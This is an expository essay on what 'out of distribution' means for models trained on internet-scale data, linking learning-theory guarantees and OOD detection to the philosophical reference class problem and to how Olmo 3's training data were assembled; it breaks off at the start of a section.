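# What "out of distribution" can mean for models trained on internet-scale data

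## What "out of distribution" meant, and why internet-scale training unsettles it

In machine learning, an input is out of distribution when it differs in some relevant way from the data the model was trained on. Engineers use the label to warn that a model's good results may not carry over to that input. Many arguments about AI safety rest on the same concern, that a system which behaved well in every test could still behave badly in circumstances unlike anything in its training. The label is easy to apply to a program that sorts photographs of dogs by breed, but much harder to apply to a large language model, because its training text includes a good part of the public internet.

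### Why guarantees need the same distribution

A distribution assigns probabilities to possible inputs, which determine how often each kind turns up. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, imagines a website that identifies a dog's breed from a picture a user uploads. The distribution of uploads might give Labradors a probability of 10 percent, greyhounds 1 percent and cats close to zero. Nobody can write out the full distribution, because it covers every photograph anyone might upload, so the developer has only a sample.

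Statisticians usually assume that every item in such a sample is drawn from the same distribution and that no draw affects any other. They call such a sample "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the eligible voters of the United States as an example. A pollster would get an i.i.d. sample of them by repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random from the entire population.

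Learning theory then extends the assumption to the future. In the classical set-up, as Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, lays it out, the training examples come from an unknown but fixed distribution p, the learner settles on a prediction rule h, and new examples then arrive from the same p. Write L(h) for the share of mistakes that h would make over the whole of p. Nobody can observe L(h), but a developer can count the mistakes on m held-out examples that played no part in choosing h. Under the assumption, each held-out example behaves like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability L(h), so measuring a model's error amounts to estimating the bias of a coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of this kind, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

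P(|measured error − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

With 10,000 held-out photographs and a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, ε is about 0.014. A breed classifier that errs on 5 percent of those photographs therefore has a true error between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The developer doesn't need to know anything about p, because the guarantee holds for any distribution as long as the new photographs come from it too.

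Error on held-out data is not a reliable guide to error in use if the new data come from a different distribution. Suppose a dog-breed classifier gets 5 percent of held-out dog photographs wrong, but one upload in five is a cat. The classifier can only answer with a breed of dog, so it gets every cat wrong, and its error in use is 0.8 × 5 percent plus 0.2 × 100 percent, or 24 percent. Holding out a million dog photographs instead of 10,000 would only measure the error on dogs more precisely. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give an extreme example, in which an adversary copies the training data and flips every label. A rule that was perfect on the old data is then wrong on all the new data. Some assumption has to connect the old data to the new, and the usual one is that both come from the same distribution. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*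 (2024) says that measuring accuracy on held-out data has been central to decades of rapid progress, and that the key assumption behind this method is that the two distributions are equal.

The assumption can fail because people react to the model. In Seldin's example, spammers rewrite their messages to get past a spam filter, so tomorrow's spam does not come from yesterday's distribution. Defining the population, which has to happen before any sampling, is also difficult. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* concedes that this is often tricky and suggests that the reader try to take a random sample of spoken English sentences. The reader would have to decide whose sentences to include, from which decade, and whether a talkative person counts for more than a quiet one. The book then sets the matter aside, as learning theory commonly does, and proceeds as if someone had already chosen a good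 population, which does little harm in the case of a dog-breed website.

### The cat and the dog-breed classifier

If a user uploads a photograph of a cat to the website, Gal calls it "out of distribution test data" and proposes that the model return a prediction together with a notice that the input lies outside its data. A diagnostic system should do the same when it receives a scan with structures absent from all its training scans. Gal also recounts the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in which a low-level component failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. A component able to report its own uncertainty could have prompted the driver to take the wheel. From early on, then, the term had a practical purpose, which was to identify unfamiliar inputs so that someone else could make the decision.

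A month after Gal's thesis, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, turned that job into a standard experiment. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection". One of their models was trained on 60,000 examples to classify handwritten digits. The last step of such a classifier, the softmax, converts raw scores into one positive number per class. These numbers sum to one, so the model has to divide 100 percent among the ten digits even when the image isn't a digit. On average, it gave its top digit 91 percent for images of random noise and 92 percent for letters in printed typefaces.

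A user who read those figures as confidence would not have suspected a problem. Still, the top probability tended to be lower for foreign images than for real digits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this difference alone was enough to detect foreign images reasonably well. Given one real digit and one noise image picked at random, the digit had the higher top probability about 90 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

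The experimenters took their outside images from other datasets. That was reasonable, because the training set was a known file and the model had one task with a fixed list of answers. Their text experiments show how much the label "outside" depended on the choice of dataset. From a collection of newsgroup messages on 20 subjects, they trained on 15 and treated the other five as outside. Had they trained on all 20, the same messages would have been inside. They also trained a model to mark parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, then tested whether its top probabilities could be used to detect text from elsewhere. Tweets were fairly easy to tell apart, at 80 percent on the same scale. Weblogs scored 61 percent, not far above guessing. Although the weblogs came from a different source, Hendrycks and Gimpel remarked that they were atypically close to the training distribution.

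The cat is a clear case for two reasons. The training photographs include no cats, and the list of breeds includes no correct answer. The second reason makes an error certain. A Labrador in a Halloween costume may be just as absent from the training photographs, but "Labrador" is on the list and the classifier may well choose it. The cat example therefore combines two ways an input can be out of distribution, and only the first, absence from the training data, still applies to models that can answer with any text.

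### Models without a single task

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model or a model that links images with text, is meant for many tasks rather than one. Its first and largest stage of training is pretraining. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next word of text gathered from the web. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes this training as adjusting the model's parameters to make each word in the corpus as probable as possible given the words before it. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use worked examples, human or AI preferences and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to shape how the model behaves.

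Most of what made the cat an easy case is missing for language models. Song and colleagues point out that a language model's training data are often inaccessible or too large to explore, and that measures designed for one task do not suit a model that can do many. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detection method for text, notes that such methods are hard to use on large language models partly because training has several phases, which makes it ambiguous which distribution counts as "in". For example, a question about tax law might resemble thousands of pretraining documents but none of the worked examples from post-training.

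Researchers who still need a clear case sometimes build one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes how hard it is to define truly out-of-distribution data for a heavily pretrained model, and so begins with a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. Those stories should contain essentially no typos, so when the experimenters add one typo to each of a chosen share of the words, they can be fairly sure the typos are new to the model. This restores the clear boundary of the dog-breed example, but only by not training the model on internet-scale data. For models that are trained on such data, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says the boundary between inside and outside the distribution has become blurry.

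### The invented object

A puzzle from online discussion of AI safety shows that missing records are only part of the problem. Someone made up the word "fnurzle", defined it as a round, pink, noisy, corrugated, sparkly thing made of glass, a few inches across, and asked a language model what would happen if a person standing in a living room let go of one. The model answered sensibly that the object would probably shatter on the floor, perhaps with some noise, and that the pieces might scatter. Almost certainly nobody had written that description before, and anyone who suspects it was in the training text can add more adjectives until the suspicion goes away.

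If "out of distribution" is to carry a warning, it cannot simply mean that a string did not appear in the training data. If a writer has even ten sensible choices for each next word, there are 10⁴⁰ possible passages of forty words, and a training set of a hundred trillion words contains at most 10¹⁴ of them. Practically every long request is therefore new, so the label would not help tell one from another. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still introduces the subject by stating that a model given an input it was not trained on will answer incorrectly, and adds that this holds especially for large models. Taken literally, the statement was already false of the dog-breed website, where every new photograph of a Labrador differs from every old one and the classifier's purpose is to recognise the breed anyway.

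The new Labrador photograph was in distribution because it belonged to a familiar kind, photographs of dogs. The text about the invented fnurzle belongs to many kinds at once. The training text contains no sentences about fnurzles, but it contains many definitions followed by questions and many accounts of glass objects hitting floors.

It would be too quick to conclude that nothing is ever outside for a language model. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that performance can drop abruptly when the input moves to a different language or to highly specialised jargon. Something real goes wrong in those cases, and the label at least points towards it. Four inputs, quite unlike one another, make it possible to test any proposed meaning of the term:

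- **(a)** A question about an invented object, such as the fnurzle.
- **(b)** One word repeated 1,700 times, followed by a question mark.
- **(c)** A question about an event that took place after the training data end.
- **(d)** A request that a model acting as an agent, with access to a company's accounts, approve a real payment run, the batch of transfers that pays staff or suppliers.

Most people would call (b) the oddest of the four, although it contains only a familiar word and a familiar punctuation mark. Input (c) may look ordinary. People have always asked "Who won the election?", and only the answer is new. Song and colleagues report that researchers have nonetheless used material from after a model's cut-off date as out-of-distribution data, because developers typically disclose that date. They warn that such tests soon become outdated as new models appear.

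Input (d) is the hardest to classify because the request could match an email in the pretraining text word for word, but the reply now moves money. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, argues that for language models the target distribution includes goals and interaction protocols (the rules by which model, users and tools exchange messages) as well as static examples. A model can therefore look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the protocol changes. The book also observes that a model's outputs influence what users send it next. Similarly, an agent halfway through a payment run is partly reading the results of its own earlier steps, which a dataset collected beforehand could not have contained.

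Calling any of these inputs "out of distribution" therefore does not specify whether it falls outside the pretraining text, the post-training examples, the tests the developer ran, or the requests the model receives in ordinary use. It also leaves open whether that distinction matters for safety. A company deciding whether to let the agent approve payments wants to know how likely the agent is to approve a fraudulent one, and it is not obvious that knowing whether a request falls inside or outside any of those populations would help the company estimate this.

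## The reference class problem in the philosophy of probability

The problem of deciding what to compare a new case with is much older than machine learning. Philosophers of probability call it the reference class problem. A reference class is a group whose frequency is applied to an individual case, as when an insurer treats a customer as one of many men aged fifty. Every individual belongs to many such groups, and the frequencies usually differ between them.

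### John Smith in Madeira

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, in a passage from the 1876 edition that *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints. In earlier chapters, Venn had started from a known series of cases, such as eight out of ten men aged fifty living eleven more years, and asked what followed for John Smith, who is fifty and hopes to reach sixty-one. In this passage, he starts with only John Smith and asks how to find the series.

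Smith might be English and also consumptive, as people with tuberculosis were then called. Venn supposed, for the sake of argument, that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten consumptives. Both figures can be true as long as English consumptives are a small part of each group. A doctor who thinks of Smith as English will keep him at home, while one who thinks of him as consumptive will send him to Madeira, and both will have equally good statistics for their decision.

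The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach used an easier case, in which an X-ray shows that a patient's tuberculosis is serious. The patient belongs both to the class of all tuberculosis patients and to the class of serious cases, which have different outlooks. Hardly anyone would ignore the X-ray. All serious cases are tuberculosis cases, so using the narrower class only adds information, whereas neither of Smith's two classes contains the other.

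### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. If two classes overlap, he would take the part they share, so a man of 21 with tuberculosis belongs with other 21-year-olds who have it. For John Smith, the rule selects English people with tuberculosis, provided there are suitable statistics on them.

Adding details to a reference class narrows it until it has only one member. An American court came close to this in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total for all eight. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which treated Shonubi as a class of his own, and the judgment based on it was set aside. A second estimate used the amounts found on 117 Nigerian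 smugglers caught at the same airport during the period of his trips. Critics asked why the class should not have been all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, where he worked.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) raises a more technical objection. Suppose that 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. The class containing Eric and every jaundiced patient without hepatitis is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients. Its statistics are excellent, and its hepatitis rate is close to zero. Since anyone can build such a class for almost any question, Reichenbach's rule needs some limit on what counts as a class. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and John Pollock both excluded classes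 formed by joining others with "or". This rules out the class built around Eric, but also some classes with useful statistics. For example, Tay-Sachs disease occurs in babies from two separate populations, and under this restriction a doctor who knew only the combined rate could not use it.

Kyburg also changed the rule itself. Suppose we know that between 70 and 80 percent of birds chirp, but only that between 0 and 99 percent of magpies do. For a magpie called Tweety, the narrowest class gives a range of 0 to 99 percent, which is almost useless. Kyburg's "strength rule" instead uses the more precise range for birds in general, because nothing known about magpies contradicts it.

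The strength rule fails when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. For example, Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease develops in 15 percent of people with high cholesterol and 9 percent of heavy smokers, but nobody has statistics for people with both. Bacchus and colleagues report that Kyburg's system puts Fred's probability of heart disease somewhere between 0 and 100 percent. They object that someone with conflicting evidence still has to act, and that some combination of the two figures would be a better guide than none.

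Wesley Salmon, another American philosopher, wanted the class to be homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant fact would divide it. Within a class A, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

where the bar means "given". Salmon's advice was to divide a broad class by every relevant property and by no irrelevant one. Smith's tuberculosis would then count and his hair colour would not, which gives a reason both to narrow the class and to stop. But finding out whether a property is relevant takes statistics on the smaller class, and those are often what is missing. There is a deeper worry too. If causes fully determine who lives and who dies, a perfectly homogeneous class contains only people who will live or only people who will die. Salmon allowed people to stop at the properties they know to be relevant, which makes the answer depend on what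 somebody happens to have measured.

### The next Welsh medical question

An invented example shows how much the results of these rules can differ. Suppose a language model gets 2 percent of medical questions wrong and 9 percent of questions in Welsh, with both rates based on thousands of test questions. The tests included only six medical questions in Welsh, all of which the model got right, and a user now asks it a seventh.

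The two well-measured rates barely constrain the error rate on medical questions in Welsh. If users send 10,000 medical questions and 2,000 Welsh ones, the model will make about 200 mistakes on the medical questions and 180 on the Welsh ones. If 100 questions are both medical and Welsh, the model could get all of them wrong, or none, without changing either total.

Under Reichenbach's rule, the choice of class depends on whether six cases are enough. If they are, the error rate is zero and the seventh answer is certain to be right. That is not believable, because a model that errs 9 percent of the time would still get six in a row right 57 percent of the time. If six cases are too few, the next candidates are the classes "medical" and "Welsh", and neither is narrower than the other. Reichenbach accepted that the frequencies in two classes do not determine the frequency in their overlap. He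 advised collecting more cases from the overlap, which is sensible but cannot be done in time for the seventh question.

Kyburg would use ranges. Six correct answers out of six are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any error rate up to about 39 percent. If the medical rate were the only other statistic, the strength rule would allow us to use 2 percent, because it lies inside that range. But the Welsh rate of 9 percent also lies inside it. The two rates conflict and neither class contains the other, so neither rate can be preferred. That leaves a range of 0 to 39 percent, or 0 to 100 percent for anyone who thinks six answers are too few to count as a statistic.

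For Salmon, subject and language are both relevant among questions in general, so dividing by both leads back to the class of six Welsh medical questions. It is unclear whether language still matters once a question is medical. Six correct answers in a row would have an 89 percent chance if the error rate were 2 percent and a 57 percent chance if it were 9 percent, so they are poor evidence either way. Someone who starts from medical questions and sees no sign that language matters among them will settle on an error rate of 2 percent, while someone who starts from Welsh questions and sees no sign that subject matters will settle on 9 percent.

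Combining the figures, as Bacchus and colleagues recommend in general, also requires an assumption. A simple one is that subject and language each multiply the odds of a mistake by a fixed factor, regardless of the other. The calculation then needs the model's error rate over all questions. If that rate is 3 percent, the estimate for the seventh question is about 6 percent, but if it is 5 percent, the estimate falls below 4 percent. The assumption may also be false, because a model could be weak specifically on Welsh medical vocabulary.

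### Why other theories of probability meet the same problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the four main rivals to frequentism face the problem in their own forms. Philosophers have often treated it as a difficulty for frequentists in particular, who define probability as frequency within a class and so cannot assign John Smith a single probability.

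On the classical theory, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so someone must first divide the possibilities into cases. In a standard puzzle, a factory makes cubes with edges up to one foot long. The chance that a cube's edge is half a foot or less is one half if equal ranges of length are equally possible, but one quarter if equal ranges of face area are, because a half-foot edge gives a face of a quarter of a square foot and the largest possible face is one square foot.

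The logical theory treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. "Smith is English" and "Smith is consumptive" support different conclusions about how Madeira would affect him. Rudolf Carnap, the theory's best-known defender, required people to use all their evidence, but the probability they reach still depends on the language they use to describe that evidence and on how they measure support.

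A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, such as the tendency of a coin and a tossing machine to produce heads. The set-up also has to be described, and the same toss fits both "this coin, tossed" and "this coin, tossed at this speed from this height", which may have different propensities.

Subjectivists, who take probabilities to be degrees of belief, seem best placed to avoid the reference class problem. If a person's beliefs need only obey the rules of probability, Smith's doctor may choose any number and needs no class. Hájek objects that such a theory leaves it unclear why anyone should be guided by the number. A stricter subjectivist might require beliefs to match known frequencies, but then the doctor has to decide which frequencies to use.

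Hájek also separates the metaphysical question of what Smith's probability of reaching sixty-one really is from the epistemological question of which probability a person should rely on. He thinks the metaphysical question can be dissolved by taking conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones from them, as P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). On Hájek's proposal, the probability of an error could be 2 percent given a medical question and 9 percent given a Welsh question. Both statements would be complete, with no underlying unconditional probability that either could get wrong.

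That removes the contradiction but doesn't settle whether a clinic should show the seventh answer to a patient, and Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) adds that conditions alone may not determine the probability either. Two mortality tables can give different chances of death for a consumptive Englishman of fifty, even though both use that same description.

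### Exchangeability

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to develop the subjective theory, gave subjectivists a precise way to ask which cases belong together. A person regards a sequence of cases as exchangeable if reordering the outcomes would not change the probability they assign to it. For the Welsh medical questions, getting only the second question wrong would be exactly as probable as getting only the fifth wrong. Regarding the cases as exchangeable means judging that nothing known about any of them sets it apart from the others.

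De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence to be exchangeable must reason as if every case had the same unknown error rate θ. The probability of a particular sequence with k errors among n cases is

∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

where μ expresses the person's opinion about θ before seeing any cases. This recovers much of the i.i.d. assumption of learning theory, but from a person's judgement instead of from a fact about how the data arose. Choosing a reference class becomes a matter of deciding which past cases are exchangeable with the next one.

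Suppose someone judges the seventh Welsh medical question exchangeable with only the earlier six, and began by thinking every error rate equally plausible. They would put the probability of an error at one in eight, or 12.5 percent. Someone who began by expecting an error rate of about 5 percent, and held that opinion as firmly as if it rested on twenty earlier questions, would put it at one in 26, or just under 4 percent. Someone who sees no relevant difference between Welsh medical questions and other medical questions would stay close to 2 percent, and de Finetti's theorem gives no grounds for choosing among these opinions.

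The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 why data alone can't settle which reference class to use. In their example, 20 of 40 treated patients recover, compared with 16 of 40 untreated ones, so the treatment looks helpful. But 60 percent of men recover with it and 70 percent without, and the figures for women are 20 and 30 percent, so it looks harmful for both sexes. It looks helpful overall only because most of the treated patients are men, who recover more often with or without it. A doctor should use the figures for the patient's own sex.

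Lindley and Novick then kept the same numbers but changed what they described. The treated and untreated patients became white and black varieties of a plant, recovery became a high yield, and sex became height. The black variety yields better among both tall and short plants, but the farmer should plant the white, which yields better overall, because variety affects how tall a plant grows and the farmer can choose the variety but not the height. The same table therefore has to be read by the divided classes for the patients and by the combined class for the plants, and only knowledge of how the numbers came about can settle which reading is right.

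### Many predictions at once

So far, the problem has concerned the probability of a single case. A hospital or an insurer makes thousands of predictions, possibly with a forecasting model. If each prediction is open to dispute, it seems that two forecasters could fit all the evidence equally well and still disagree about a large share of the population, which would cast doubt on the whole system.

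Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that this need not happen, because people can test a large disagreement. For example, two forecasters might predict the language model's mistakes and disagree only about Welsh medical questions. Forecaster A gives these questions the medical rate of 2 percent, and forecaster B gives them the Welsh rate of 9 percent.

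1. Find the cases on which the forecasts differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If there are very few, stop.
2. Separate the cases where A's forecast is higher from those where B's is higher, and keep the larger group.
3. Measure how often the outcome actually occurs in that group. The two average forecasts are more than the tolerance apart, so at least one of them must miss the measured rate by more than half the tolerance.
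4. Shift that forecaster's numbers, for this group only, until their average matches the measured rate.
5. Start again with the corrected forecaster.

Each correction reduces the forecaster's squared error, the average squared gap between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the language model made a mistake, 0 if it answered correctly). If the group makes up a share s of all cases and the correction shifts the group's forecasts by d, the squared error falls by s × d². Since s and d each have a minimum size and squared error can't go below zero, the process has to end.

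Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, a tenth of all questions are medical questions in Welsh, and someone checks 1,000 of those. The language model gets 60 wrong, or 6 percent. Forecaster A's estimate was four points too low, so A moves to 6 percent. B is still at 9 percent, but the procedure stops because the three-point difference is within the tolerance. As Roth and colleagues stress, the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth, though each correction does reduce a forecaster's squared error.

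Researchers have nonetheless found many equally accurate models that disagree with one another. Roth and colleagues explain that those researchers compared models of a fixed type, such as neural networks that share a design. The procedure Roth and colleagues propose may produce a model of a different type from either of the two original models.

The guarantee is weakest for unusual people. The two forecasters may agree about 99 percent of the population but disagree about Kasey, who is in the other 1 percent. Roth and colleagues answer that because such people are few, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. That is a reasonable policy for a hospital that can recognise the disputed cases and has time to review them, but it doesn't provide a probability for Kasey, or for the seventh Welsh medical question if such questions are rare.

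"Few" here means a small share of the distribution from which the forecasters' data came. Roth and colleagues note that if the sampling was faulty, the forecasters might still disagree about many actual people. The two sides have to agree on the population before they can use the procedure to settle anything else.

A forecaster is calibrated within a group if its forecasts match the outcomes in that group. For example, when it gives answers to medical questions a 2 percent chance of error, about 2 percent of them should be wrong. Multicalibration is a related guarantee that requires the average forecast to be close to the average outcome in every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. Computer scientists have methods for achieving this with a manageable amount of data, although they need more data as the rarest group on the list gets rarer. A multicalibrated forecaster could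 be right on average for medical questions, Welsh questions and questions from teenagers at once, but two such forecasters can still disagree about individual cases.

The list of groups can't include every possible group, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all of them, as Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. For example, one possible group contains every question that the language model will get wrong. The error rate there is 100 percent, so a forecaster who gave any of those questions a lower chance of error is not calibrated within that group. Nobody could have identified this group in advance, so multicalibration uses groups that people can identify from the information they have. Hu mainly argues against the claim that scores calibrated within each race or sex "mean the same thing" for every individual. A person also belongs to many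 other groups, and calibration within one group is not a reason to use that group to interpret the person's score.

Some philosophers see neural networks as another reason for optimism about the reference class problem. Reichenbach wanted narrow classes with reliable statistics, but these aims conflict because a narrow class has few members. A deep neural network can use thousands of features of each case, which resembles using a very narrow class, and still predict new cases well. Older statistical methods given that many features tend to fit accidental patterns in their data. Training appears to push many networks towards simple solutions that give irrelevant features little weight, which is roughly what Salmon asked for.

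This argument has force where a network has been shown to predict well, as in classifying familiar kinds of images. But the evidence of good prediction comes from new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases, and slight changes to an image can make some networks misclassify it completely. Networks also still group cases. They learn which ones to treat alike, and two equally accurate networks may group them differently.

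### Choosing a class for a purpose

Höltgen goes further than any of these replies and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, meaning a choice of which facts to record about a case and a way of turning those facts into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably based on statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks there was no truer number for the doctors to discover, and that she was entitled to call 87 percent her own risk as long as she understood that it depended on their method.

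What makes such numbers useful, for Höltgen, is that they add up correctly over some set of cases that matters to the person using them. If a method gives probabilities p₁ to p_d for d events, and each y is 1 when its event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the requirement is

p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d

A clinic that expects 500 medical questions in Welsh wants to know how many answers will be wrong. A forecast error rate of 2 percent implies 10 mistakes, and 9 percent implies 45. A company answering medical questions in all languages may care only about its total number of mistakes, and the 2 percent forecast works for that. The two can use different methods without contradicting each other, because they want correct totals for different sets of questions.

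This does settle something the older rules left open. Reichenbach, Kyburg and Salmon looked for features that would make a class the right one for an individual, whereas Höltgen starts from the decision someone has to make. The clinic should care about Welsh medical questions because those are the ones its patients will ask, but the difficulty is that it has seen only six of them.

Höltgen uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality to show when past success is a reason to expect more. Suppose a method's forecasts are off by 20 percentage points on average over a whole population. At most about 10 percent of samples of 200 cases would make the method look accurate to within five points, and less than 0.5 percent of samples of 500 would. For samples of six, the inequality guarantees only that the share is below 94 percent. Höltgen also grants that someone facing a few grave decisions, such as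 choosing a cancer treatment, can't count on the errors balancing out.

As with the held-out dog photographs, a large sample helps only if it comes from the right population. The clinic could check thousands of Welsh questions from a medical exam for doctors and still learn little about what worried patients will type at night. So the clinic can know which cases matter without knowing which population its existing data represent.

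## Which population the training data of a general-purpose model represents

Few developers publish enough about their training data for an outsider to say what population it might represent. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, because it released its Olmo 3 language models with the data and code used to build them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes each step from web crawl to finished model. The models are small by current standards, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, but their pretraining text comes from largely the same kinds of sources as other open models' does.

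### From web crawl to training mixture

The web text started as 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies large numbers of web pages. The snapshots run from 2013 to the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents. The developers removed spam and adult sites, then documents that were very short or very long. The length filter alone removed about 40 percent of the collection. Further filters removed pages with too many symbols, repetitive pages and pages in languages other than English, leaving 38.7 billion documents. These filters target pages like input (b), the single repeated word, so such pages should be rarer in the training data than on the web.

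Most of the remaining documents were copies. Deleting exact duplicates reduced the total to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-duplicates reduced it to 9.8 billion. The developers then cut passages that recurred across pages, such as headers and footers, and ended with 9.7 billion documents. Removing copies changes how often each kind of text appears, since a notice copied onto a thousand sites now counts once. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number of copies is some evidence of a page's quality, but they preferred to remove the copies and put repetition back later, where they wanted it.

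The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality. A small classifier scored the pages for quality. Its examples of good text came from chatbot conversations, instruction data and a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and its examples of bad text came from ordinary web pages. "High quality" therefore partly meant "similar to a helpful answer". The developers discarded the bottom 40 percent of each topic and allowed pages in the top tier to appear up to seven times.

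The developers set the proportions of the topics by experiment. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. From those results they estimated which mixture would do best on average, subject to a limit on repetition. That mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. Optimising separately for mathematics, programming or general questions produced three other mixtures, so the choice of benchmark partly determined how common each kind of text would be.

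The cleaned pool from all sources held 9.31 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the final pretraining mixture held 5.93 trillion. The last column below shows each source's tokens in the mixture divided by its tokens in the pool. A figure above one means that the average text from that source appeared more than once.

| Source | Share of pool | Share of mixture | Mixture tokens per pool token |
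|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Research papers with typesetting code | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Ettinger and colleagues call the proportions of the pool the "natural distribution", although the pool is what remained after filters removed more than nine tenths of the crawled web documents.

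Filtering may have brought the data closer to the text people actually read, since few people choose to read spam or the same page many times over. But the developers were trying to raise benchmark scores, not to match what people read, and they had no step that would have detected a shift away from readers' habits.

### What the later stages add

Before post-training, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills, such as mathematics. This stage used 100 billion tokens. The developers label about 58 percent of them synthetic, meaning that a program or another AI model wrote or reworked the text. For one dataset, a model rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions. For another, the developers generated 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems that accompany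 a mathematics benchmark. Ordinary web pages made up a little over a quarter of the midtraining data, and the developers kept them partly to avoid moving too far from the pretraining distribution.

The next stage taught the models to handle long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About a third of this text came from long academic PDFs, some with artificial exercises inserted, and the rest repeated the midtraining mixture.

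Post-training then produced several versions. For the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering, the developers used three kinds of data:

- **Worked examples.** There were about 2.25 million, of which 42 percent concerned mathematics and science and 30 percent programming. Only 3 percent of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Other AI models wrote most of the answers.
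- **Preferences.** Each of 200,000 prompts came with two answers, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker one, and training pushed Olmo towards the stronger model's answer.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Olmo wrote its own answers to about 105,000 prompts, and a program or another model scored them.

Even the real conversations did not keep their original frequencies. The developers removed or thinned out basic greetings and requests for images that users had sent, because doing so seemed to improve the model's behaviour. While preparing prompts for reinforcement learning, they found that a character called Natsuki, from users' role-playing, appeared in 1,284 of about 58,000 samples, and they limited each character to ten samples. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from text it has just written, so that text changes as the model changes, even if the prompts stay the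 same.

### Candidate reference populations

A document in Olmo 3's training data belongs to many populations at once, including the list of training items, the weighted mixture, the web, all the text that people could have written, and the data from a single training stage.

The list of training items is the most definite candidate. Anyone can download and search it, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found test questions in it that way. Counting the items that mention tuberculosis requires no statistical inference. But almost no long request appears in the list, so the list can't be used to classify a new request until someone decides which items are similar enough to count. It remains an open question whether a definite list is enough to make "in distribution" well defined.

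The weighted mixture treats the training data as a distribution from which the developer draws. If there are K sources, the probability of a document x is

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + w_K p_K(x)

where each w is the weight the developer gave a source and each p(x) is how often x turns up within that source. The weights make a large difference to individual documents. A web page that appears seven times in Olmo 3's mixture is about 11 times as probable there as in the pool, while a page from the bottom 40 percent of its topic has a probability of zero.

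Of the candidates, the mixture fits the i.i.d. assumption best, because the developer's software selects the documents according to known weights. Error on text held out from the mixture is therefore a good estimate of error on the rest of it. But users' requests don't come from the mixture. A company that wants to know how a model will handle its customers' questions learns little from the average error on text in which mathematical pages have seven times their share of the pool.

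People usually take the population to be "the internet", but that is hard to define. Olmo 3's encyclopaedia text ends in March 2023, its main web crawl in December 2024 and some of its midtraining pages in June 2025, so the data do not represent the web at any one time. Crawlers also miss private messages and most pages behind a login. Defining the population also requires deciding whether each page counts equally or in proportion to its readers.

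### Text that could have been written

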